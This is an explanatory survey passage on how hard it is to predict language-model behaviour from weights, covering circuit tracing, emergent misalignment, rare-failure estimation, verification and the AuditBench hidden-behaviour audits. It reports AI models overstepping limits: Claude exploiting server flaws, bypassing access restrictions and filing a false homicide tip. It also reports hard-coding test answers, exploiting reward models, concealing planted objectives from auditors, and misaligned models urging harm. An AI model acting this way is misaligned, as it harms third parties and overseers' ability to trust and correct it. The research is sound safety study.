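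Each test needs only one more forward pass, so a program can work through a model's connections one by one and discard those with little effect. The small set of parts and connections that remains, called a circuit, can still do the task.

### How much of a large model researchers can trace

Patching shows which parts matter but not what they represent, and in large models many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method that addresses both problems. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons that produces nearly the same results using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then traced how the active features influence each other and the output for a single prompt.

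To make this manageable, they hold the model's attention fixed at the values it had on that prompt. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features and from the words of the prompt, plus an error term for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. Because attention is fixed, the resulting diagram can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to image generators, keeps the error terms as separate points in its diagrams. Each of these diagrams explains one feature at one step, not a whole image.

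Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used the method on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit by adding modulo 10. They reported that their tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. In a smaller test model, the substitute's top prediction for the next word matched the original's about half the time.

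Later work has made tracing easier. *ADAG* (2026) traces the model's own neurons instead of a trained substitute, and a program sorts them into groups and describes each group in words. This avoids the substitute's errors, but the circuit omits the many neurons whose estimated contributions are too small to pass a cutoff. Researchers have also set clearer standards for claims based on traces. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes work by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen on whether models plan rhymes in advance. They accept that a model planned a word only if it represents the word before writing it and this representation influences what it writes.

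On narrow tasks, the share explained can be much higher. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the gap between the scores for the right and wrong answers. They measured this by replacing those neurons' activations with the ones from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. They used only statements that the models had classified correctly.

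Such figures depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Some tests of a circuit keep every outgoing connection from each of its parts, while stricter tests keep only the connections that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the looser test could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the whole field, still concluded that understanding of models' internal mechanisms lags behind their capabilities, and that it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

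### Activations that never occur naturally

In the patched "exclusive or" network, A had an activation of 2 while B had 0. No input produces that combination or an output of 2, so the network's behavior under this intervention may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is hard to avoid. Suppose that the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods push activations out of their natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a route through the network that ordinary inputs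 never use, particularly if that route happens to produce the answer the researcher expected.

Liu and Chen tested this by planting such routes in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights. In the simplest version, they added ReLU neurons that turn on only when a certain signal exceeds its highest value on any of the test sentences. The added neurons therefore stay at zero on those sentences, and the model's answers don't change. Liu and Chen could switch the planted routes off, so they knew exactly which interventions depended on those routes.

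They then used a popular method that searches by gradient descent for the activation change that best switches the model's answer. On the he-or-she task, 81% to 100% of the successful changes it found worked mainly through the planted routes, except when every neuron in the route stayed within its usual range. On a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", the original GPT-2 mostly did not use the planted routes, but larger models used them more.

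Liu and Chen also offer a partial remedy. Their check holds later neurons within their natural ranges and measures how much of the model's decision disappears. It detected misleading successes well when individual neurons left their usual ranges, but it was much less reliable in the larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. In GPT-2, they also penalized the search for producing unnatural activations later in the network. The share of successes that depended on planted routes fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

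The planted routes show only that the problem is possible. In models without them, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In a more restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B, however, up to about 30% of the successes on the "is" or "are" task did. The check behind these figures misses almost all routes made of unusual combinations, so the frequency of those routes is unknown.

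Other researchers check that the activations they insert look normal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions in Google's Gemma 3 changed the overall size of the activations by no more than its natural variation. This is less reassuring than it seems, because on the he-or-she task Liu and Chen found that the misleading successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

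### Parts that compensate for a missing one

Removing a part may have little effect even if the model relies on it. Suppose a main part *p* normally has an activation of 1, a backup computes *b* = ReLU(1 − *p*), and the output is *p* + *b*. In normal use, *b* is 0 and the output is 1. Without *p*, *b* rises to 1 and the output stays at 1. Removing only the backup also leaves the output at 1, so someone who tests one part at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both brings the output to 0.

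Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three of the units in its attention layers, called heads, are largely responsible for producing the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

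Gong and colleagues proved that measuring each part in the intact model cannot always distinguish an inactive backup from a part that does nothing, so removing parts one at a time may miss a hidden objective. They therefore remove each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and look for candidates whose removal has a larger effect the second time. In the small example above, removing *b* changes the output by 0 in the first case and by 1 in the second.

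In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a real backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the ranking was no better than chance, so the method depends on knowing which main heads to remove first.

Ahmad and colleagues think that compensation is more regular than it looks. On their account, the compensating parts do not switch on in an emergency. Many of them are counterweights that always push against the main signal, and when a researcher removes the signal, the push disappears too. They tested this by weakening the main neurons' signal in stages instead of deleting it, and describe each later part's contribution as a straight line:

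*contribution = constant + γ × strength of the main signal*

A negative γ means the part is a counterweight. Of 81 parts tested, 68 responded reliably to the main signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at other strengths fairly well. The alignment between two parts' weights roughly predicted the size of γ. If this holds more widely, researchers could partly predict compensation from the weights before removing anything.

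*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that counterweights are only part of the explanation. In a model with 410 million weights, some heads acted like counterweights by suppressing the answer, and they gradually suppressed it less as ten other heads were removed one by one. A separate group of backup heads also became more active. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backups did not reproduce this increase in activity, so at least some of the compensation takes a less direct route.

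### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even a successful set of interventions may fit more than one explanation. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that chooses the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the model's total, and share only 96. Each circuit gets every test sentence right when all the other connections are set to zero.

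Removing either circuit and keeping the rest of the model lowers accuracy to about 46%, roughly the result of guessing between two names. Each circuit looks essential by this common test, yet the other can do the task almost entirely without it. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to do a task, and that researchers should stop calling it *the* mechanism.

But cutting 96% of a model's connections is an extreme intervention. Liu and Chen's results show that an automatic search can find routes that a model doesn't normally use, and one or both of these circuits may be such a route. Chen and colleagues, however, regard having several mechanisms as part of the model's normal operation, and they prove, under some assumptions, that large networks should contain many of them.

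A much smaller network has the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or". They checked every possible circuit in it and found 85 that gave perfect answers. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical operations such as "and" and "or". Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the options to one.

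Some of these differences may be superficial. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for one task, copying a token from earlier in the text. The circuits differed depending on whether the tokens were common or rare, but the models may still process them in the same way. Connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and activations were interchangeable between them. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The tests can detect a difference when there is one, as they did in small networks trained to follow two separate rules. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search several times and keeping the parts that appear in most runs.

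Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. They also found fewer competing explanations in networks trained on several tasks at once, so language models, which learn many tasks, might also have fewer.

They also mention a more relaxed view, that several explanations are acceptable as long as each one predicts and controls the network's behaviour. Classical mechanics similarly has two formulations, named after Lagrange and Hamilton, which start from different quantities. But these are provably equivalent for a very wide range of systems, so a physicist can use either one to predict the result of a new experiment. Agreement on a set of test sentences doesn't prove that two circuits are equivalent, and they may give different answers on a sentence that nobody has tried.

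## A model trained on insecure code: predicting behaviour on untried inputs

In early 2025, researchers at the nonprofit Truthful AI trained language models to write code that hackers could exploit. The resulting models also praised Nazis and said that AI should enslave humans, although the training examples contained only programming. Jan Betley, one of the researchers, called this a "totally accidental finding".

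### 6,000 examples of bad code

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), Betley and colleagues started with several large models, including GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT. They fine-tuned these models (trained them further) on a much smaller dataset of 6,000 programming requests, such as writing a function that copies a file, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. Nothing in the data pointed out the flaws.

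The team then asked the new version of GPT-4o to rate the security of its own code, and it gave a score of 15 out of 100. It gave 40 for how well its aims matched human values. These scores made the researchers suspicious, so they asked it for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. They then asked harmless questions, and it gave alarming answers. When they asked for its wish, it replied that it wanted to kill humans who were dangerous to it. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested poisoning him.

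The model gave answers like these 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The same question could get a harmless answer on one run and a malicious one on the next. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

They also trained models on altered versions of the data. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes several of these controls:

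| Further training | Harmful answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|
| None | Almost never |
| 6,000 examples of insecure code | 20% or 5.9%, depending on the questions |
| The same requests with secure code | None |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it for teaching | None |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Only when the trigger appears |
| Only 500 different examples of insecure code | Few |

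The teaching version is the most informative control. Its answers were identical to those in the original dataset, and only the requests differed, so the insecure code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues also compared their models with "jailbroken" models, fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The insecure-code models refused such requests much more often, but they also gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often.

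The researchers had every training example and could ask the models as many questions as they liked. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The second is an open-weight model, so anyone could also read all its weights. This access did not lead anyone to predict the result. Before publishing, the team asked other AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the actual result highly surprising.

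Once the fine-tuned model existed, finding out how it would answer "What is your wish?" took a few seconds. But nobody had a reason to ask a coding model that question until this one gave itself a low score.

### What follow-up work found about the cause

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it does not depend on code. They generated bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 requests in each. Training on any one of these sets made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and more so than training on insecure code did. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers, even though a reward is a single number and contains no malicious text to imitate.

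To look for a cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen a lot after fine-tuning on bad data, and tested each one by steering, an intervention that adds a multiple of the feature to the model's activations:

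*new activations = old activations + strength × feature direction*

Of the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment, the top one is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. A character who gives harmful advice on purpose is more likely to write insecure code, so strengthening that character lowers the loss on the new examples. This also strengthens the character's other habits. The explanation fits the teaching control, because a teacher who shows a flaw on request need not be malicious.

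The erosion of safety training by narrow fine-tuning can't be the whole cause, although the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers it as another explanation. Wang and colleagues ran the same experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the standard version.

The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. In mixtures of good and bad examples, misaligned answers first appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the examples were bad, though the behavioural test still gave a score of zero. This is good evidence that white-box methods can detect a change before black-box ones do. But Wang and colleagues point out that theirs was an easy case because they already knew which behaviour to look for, a grading program could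 recognize it, and the fine-tuning was short. They found the feature by comparing the original model with models known to be misaligned.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on a general evil character. They argue that the harm spreads from the training data to similar prompts, and that researchers can estimate how far it will spread before any fine-tuning. They ran the original model on the fine-tuning prompts and averaged the activations. For each of 822 test prompts, they then measured

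*distance = 1 − cos(angle between the prompt's activations and that average)*

This distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Another language model scored each fine-tuned model's answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that a greater distance always went with a lower score.

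This is a real prediction, but it has limits. Li and colleagues report the correlation from the network layer where it was strongest, though they found the same pattern in many layers. They also tested only prompts that invite a harmful answer. To rank prompts by risk with this method, someone must already have a list of prompts and suspect that the training data will do harm.

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data but kept the content. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as the output of a computer function. Models trained on the code format gave about half as many misaligned answers on average.

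An intervention that reduces misalignment in one model can increase it in another. Li and colleagues trained a model on bad medical advice, and 4.5% of its answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own misalignment direction from its activations lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code version of the same model raised it to 15.3%. Earlier work had suggested that misaligned models share one such direction, whatever their training data, and that removing it would make any of them safer. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that even when the directions agree, different parts of the network might produce the behaviour.

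Their evidence against an evil character is weaker. When they instructed four ordinary models to be evil, the harmfulness of the answers was almost unrelated to distance on average, unlike in the fine-tuned models. But in one of the four, the correlation was −0.66, about the same as after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' steering results for GPT-4o also still stand. Both accounts could be partly right if fine-tuning strengthens a toxic character mainly on prompts that resemble the training data.

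*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle. In its first experiments, a few good examples removed the misalignment almost at once, though this result turned out to depend largely on the length of the answers in the two datasets. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment in GPT-4o. The paper also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. Researchers therefore have several partial explanations, but none that lets them reliably predict from a new dataset what a model trained on it will do.

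### How many prompts there are

A forward pass takes so little computation that testing every prompt might seem possible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 options for each position in a prompt. The number of different prompts of 100 tokens is

*100,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰*

A billion computers, each testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, would have tested about 4 × 10³⁵ prompts.

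Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish. But even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible 100-token prompts, and many real prompts are much longer.

Testers can't ignore the gibberish either. Li and colleagues took eight questions from the original experiments and added one or a few random tokens to the end of each, which hardly changes what the question means. For each altered prompt, they averaged the harmfulness scores of 30 answers. The averages for altered versions of one question differed by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Some of that spread must be chance, since an average of 30 random answers is only rough. But Li and colleagues could partly predict the differences from the activations, so some of them are real. The distance measure that worked for ordinary prompts didn't help here, so they needed a new one, which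 they fitted to answers from the model after it had become misaligned.

### What a million clean tests show

Testers therefore work with samples. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of uses, and testers draw *n* prompts at random from those uses. The chance that they see no failure at all is

*(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)*

This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, because *e*⁻³ ≈ 0.05. If all the tests are clean, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

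*p < 3/n*

A million tests without a failure give an upper bound of 3 failures per million uses, which still allows 3,000 failures in a billion uses.

More tests give a tighter bound on the failure rate, and for a small model they take little computation. The model with 8 billion weights in the Thinking Machines experiment gave 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds on one GPU. At that speed, a million answers take about seven hours, and a billion take about ten months, or seven hours on 1,000 GPUs. The answers also have to be graded. If the grader notices only half of the failures, a million tests with no failures found give an upper bound of 6 failures in a million instead of 3.

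A more serious difficulty is that the calculation assumes the test prompts come from the same distribution as real use. Suppose a triggered model gives a harmful answer half the time when the trigger is present, and the trigger never appears in the tests but appears in one of every 10,000 real requests. The million tests would produce no failures, but a billion uses would produce 50,000. Extra tests from the same source would not reveal the problem. A model may also behave differently in tests because it detects them.

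Even without a trigger, the failure rate of the insecure-code GPT-4o depended on which questions the researchers asked. The weights determine only how a model responds to each prompt, so its failure rate also depends on how the prompts are chosen.

### Estimating and forecasting rare behaviour

Ordinary sampling cannot distinguish between very small probabilities. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains, a sample of *n* prompts nearly always contains no failures if the failure rate is far below 1/*n*, whether that rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The paper studies a simplified version of the problem, which is to estimate how often one particular token will be the model's top choice on prompts from a given source.

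A forward pass also gives the token's score, so researchers can see how close each prompt came. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The method breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones:

*P(event) = P(reaching level 1) × P(reaching level 2, given level 1) × …*

Suppose the token's score exceeds a first level on one prompt in ten. Researchers keep those prompts, produce variations of them, and set the next level so that one in ten of the variations exceeds it. If the token comes first after eight such stages, the probability that a prompt puts it first is about (1/10)⁸, or one in 100 million. With 1,000 prompts at each stage, this takes about 8,000 forward passes, plus the work of producing the variations. Plain sampling would need about a billion forward passes to find ten cases.

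The chain works only if inputs close to the trigger change the score. A trigger that works like a password may leave the score unchanged until the whole trigger is present. A single token is also much simpler than a harmful action by an agent, which may take thousands of tokens and several replies from a website.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use small samples of prompts to predict a model's behaviour on much larger ones. For each prompt, they consider the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even if the behaviour never appears in a test. They found that the highest probability in a set of prompts grows in a regular way with the size of the set. Suppose the highest is one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000, and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continues, some prompt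 among 10 million will produce the behaviour one time in ten.

Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. A billion uses is 1,000 times a million tests, so this is the most practical method so far. However, it extrapolates a trend, as the chemists did for the FeMo-cofactor, and it works only if the later prompts come from the same source as the earlier ones. It also requires someone to name the behaviour in advance, and nobody would have thought of testing a coding assistant for admiration of Hitler.

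Developers also want examples of a rare behaviour, to see what it looks like and when it happens. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing realistic examples, using simple behaviours related to profanity or a sudden change of language. The baseline method runs the model repeatedly, collects the cases where the behaviour appears by chance, and fine-tunes a copy of the model on them. No earlier training method did better. If the behaviour appears once in a million runs, collecting 100 cases takes about 100 million runs.

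### Proving that no bad input exists

Formal verification aims to cover every input without trying them one by one. The user specifies a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the verification program decides whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output. If none does, the network is safe by that definition.

The "exclusive or" network shows how this works. Let its inputs *x₁* and *x₂* be any numbers from 0 to 1 instead of just 0 or 1, and ask whether the output can ever exceed 1. There are infinitely many inputs, but only two cases. With *s = x₁ + x₂*, neuron A always has the activation *s*:

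- If *s* is at most 1, neuron B is off and the output is *s*, which is at most 1.
- If *s* is more than 1, neuron B has the activation *s* − 1, and the output is *s* − 2(*s* − 1) = 2 − *s*, which is less than 1.

So the output never exceeds 1. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, which a computer can check quickly. But a network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one, and large language models have far more neurons.

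No known method avoids this growth in every case. Verification of this kind is NP-complete, like finding the best single determinant in chemistry. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) found flaws in the earlier proofs but did not challenge the result. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) showed that the problem remains hard for networks with just one layer and for simple specifications. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (November 2026) proved the same for ReLU networks only four neurons wide but possibly many layers deep.

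Like the hardness results in chemistry, these results concern only the worst case. Language models raise a further difficulty, because even a faster verifier would need an exact description of the forbidden outputs. "The output must not exceed 1" is exact, but nobody has written a mathematical definition of harmful advice that covers every possible answer.

### Proofs built on an understanding of the mechanism

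The proof for the "exclusive or" network was short because the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies this idea to small language-model-style networks that pick the largest of several numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form as a verifier, a program that takes the weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

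*true accuracy ≥ V(weights, explanation)*

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is poor, but the minimum may then be too low to be useful. With no explanation, the verifier has to run every input. This is easy for four numbers from 0 to 63, which have 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, but twenty numbers have 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶. *Compact Proofs* found in its experiments that a better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs, and that explanations closer to what the network does gave tighter guarantees.

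This is the most direct evidence that understanding a network can replace trying its inputs. So far it covers only networks with one attention layer and no ReLU neurons, on a toy task. The main obstacle to extending it is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer leads the next one by 2 according to the explanation, which ignores 100 small terms that could each change the lead by up to 0.03. A proof has to allow for all 100 terms reducing the lead, by a total of 3, which is more than the lead itself. If their signs were random, they would usually add up to about 0.3 or less, and the network would be right nearly every time.

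*Compact Proofs* suggests that future work could accept guarantees for the typical case instead of the worst one. That would make longer explanations usable, but it would not protect against a rare input on which all the terms push the same way. A developer who worries about such inputs, or about an attacker who searches for them, needs a worst-case guarantee.

### Which inputs will come

A network's weights apply to prompts nobody has tried, just as the Schrödinger equation applies to molecules nobody has made. Neither provides a list of what will be found.

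Chemists usually know which molecule they want to study. They also have a good sense of which molecules behave alike, so they can guess how an unfamiliar alcohol will react from the alcohols they know. Li and colleagues' distance measure is an early attempt to do the same for prompts, but its failure with random tokens shows that it is much less reliable. Chemists face a problem more like the one with networks when they release a new compound into the environment, where it comes into contact with substances they never tested it with. Language models constantly receive untested inputs, because millions of users write the prompts and agents also read whatever is on the websites they visit.

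Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that its Claude models took on real websites. In some cases the models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effect.

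Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". One of the pages was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled it in, claiming to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

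Anthropic has the weights of this model and could easily have run it on that page beforehand. The people who wrote the instructions had thought of several ways a web page might lead to harm, but not of a police tip form. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. They found that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

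Anthropic says that most of the actions in its report are forms of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is a useful description of a tendency, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not publish how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of the runs went wrong. Its staff found most of the cases by going back through transcripts from July onwards, and the review is ongoing.

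Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Rijo reports that, according to Anthropic, these tools blocked every case in the report. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence of how the tools will handle kinds of web page or action that nobody has yet thought to test.

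## Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours: showing that an objective is absent

When an audit of a language model finds no hidden objective, either the model has none or the audit missed it. To judge which is more likely, the auditor needs to know how often the same audit finds an objective that is there. Researchers can measure this by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking an auditor who doesn't know what it is to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues did this with 56 language models, which they released in February 2026.

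### Making models that keep a secret

All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each copy to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 odd behaviours. One version gives Anthropic's researchers only praise and treats everyone else normally. Another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third responds to impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the answers that the tests expect. Some of the 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery, are more habits than goals. The version that steers conversations to make the user emotionally attached is closer to having a hidden objective in the strict sense.

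The team implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 showing the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary. They trained the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations of PRISM-4 in which the evaluators had observed the behaviour. These models picked up the behaviour from the descriptions, without any conversations to imitate.

At this stage the models often confessed when asked directly, which made them too easy to audit. The team used a program to write prompts designed to elicit confessions, and another language model to rewrite those confessions into answers that did not reveal the behaviour. It trained some models only to imitate the rewritten answers. It trained others with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also makes the original confessions less likely, and these models concealed their behaviours better. Fourteen behaviours,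 two ways of implanting them and two ways of training against confession make 56 models. All 56 still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

### What the investigating agent found

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and instructed to find the planted behaviour. The agent questioned a model until the agent itself had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model, which was given the answer, judged any guess correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 runs.

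With nothing but ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three of the additional tools change how the model produces text:

- Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the model's answer, which the model then has to continue.
- User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which can reveal what kind of user it met in training.
- Text completion gives the model plain text to continue, with no conversation around it.

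Users can't do any of these in an ordinary chat window, but they count as black-box methods because they don't read or change the model's activations. Each also had an assisted version, in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and gave the agent the results.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
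| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

Two of the five white-box tools steered the model, one towards honesty and the other towards confession. The third was a sparse autoencoder, of the kind that OpenAI used to study emergent misalignment. The fourth, the logit lens, applies the model's last step to activations from an earlier layer to show which tokens are already most likely there. The fifth, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

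The white-box tools helped most on models that were trained on documents and then trained to imitate the rewritten answers. On these models, the agent succeeded 46.9% of the time on average with a white-box tool, compared with 40.2% with chat alone and 86.6% with assisted text completion. On models trained with KTO, the agent's success rate was between 3 and 4 percentage points lower with the white-box tools than with no extra tool.

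The agent's success depended at least as much on how a model had learned its hidden behaviour as on the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and gone through KTO. Nine of the twelve tools lowered its success rate on that second group, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points. Even with assisted text completion, which had a 58% success rate overall, the agent succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups that had learned from documents, but in only about 31% on the other half of the models.

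### Good clues that the agent did not use

Tools sometimes greatly increased the agent's success rate. One behaviour is scepticism towards AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On one model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone. With the sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with the activation oracle and 15 with assisted prefilling.

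More often, a tool that produced accurate clues when tested alone did little to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and attribute it partly to the agent not using its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent had prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

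Some tools also distracted the agent. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped it spot excessive deference to users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but made it worse at spotting a strong concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60). Steering towards honesty hurt the agent's results more, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those faults.

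The third difficulty was getting from a clue to the right guess. For a model that hard-codes test answers, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These were a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It also misread black-box clues. Petri's summaries described one model's steadily growing enthusiasm quite directly, but the agent took it for flattery.

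So the low scores for white-box tools show what one small model could do in 25,000 tokens with the information in activations, and don't show that activations contain less information about a secret than answers do. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap. They had to filter the white-box output heavily before the agent could use it, and they think further work on the tools would probably improve the results.

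### Four human teams

An earlier experiment seemed to favour examining a model's internals. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They wrote documents describing 52 invented flaws. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and the trained model added chocolate to its recipes. It also exploited some flaws that were described in the documents but that it hadn't been trained to exploit, which suggests it had learned the general aim of exploiting reward models as well as a list of tricks. Marks and colleagues then trained it not to reveal this aim.

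Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and the fourth could only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the first three teams found the objective and the fourth did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data.

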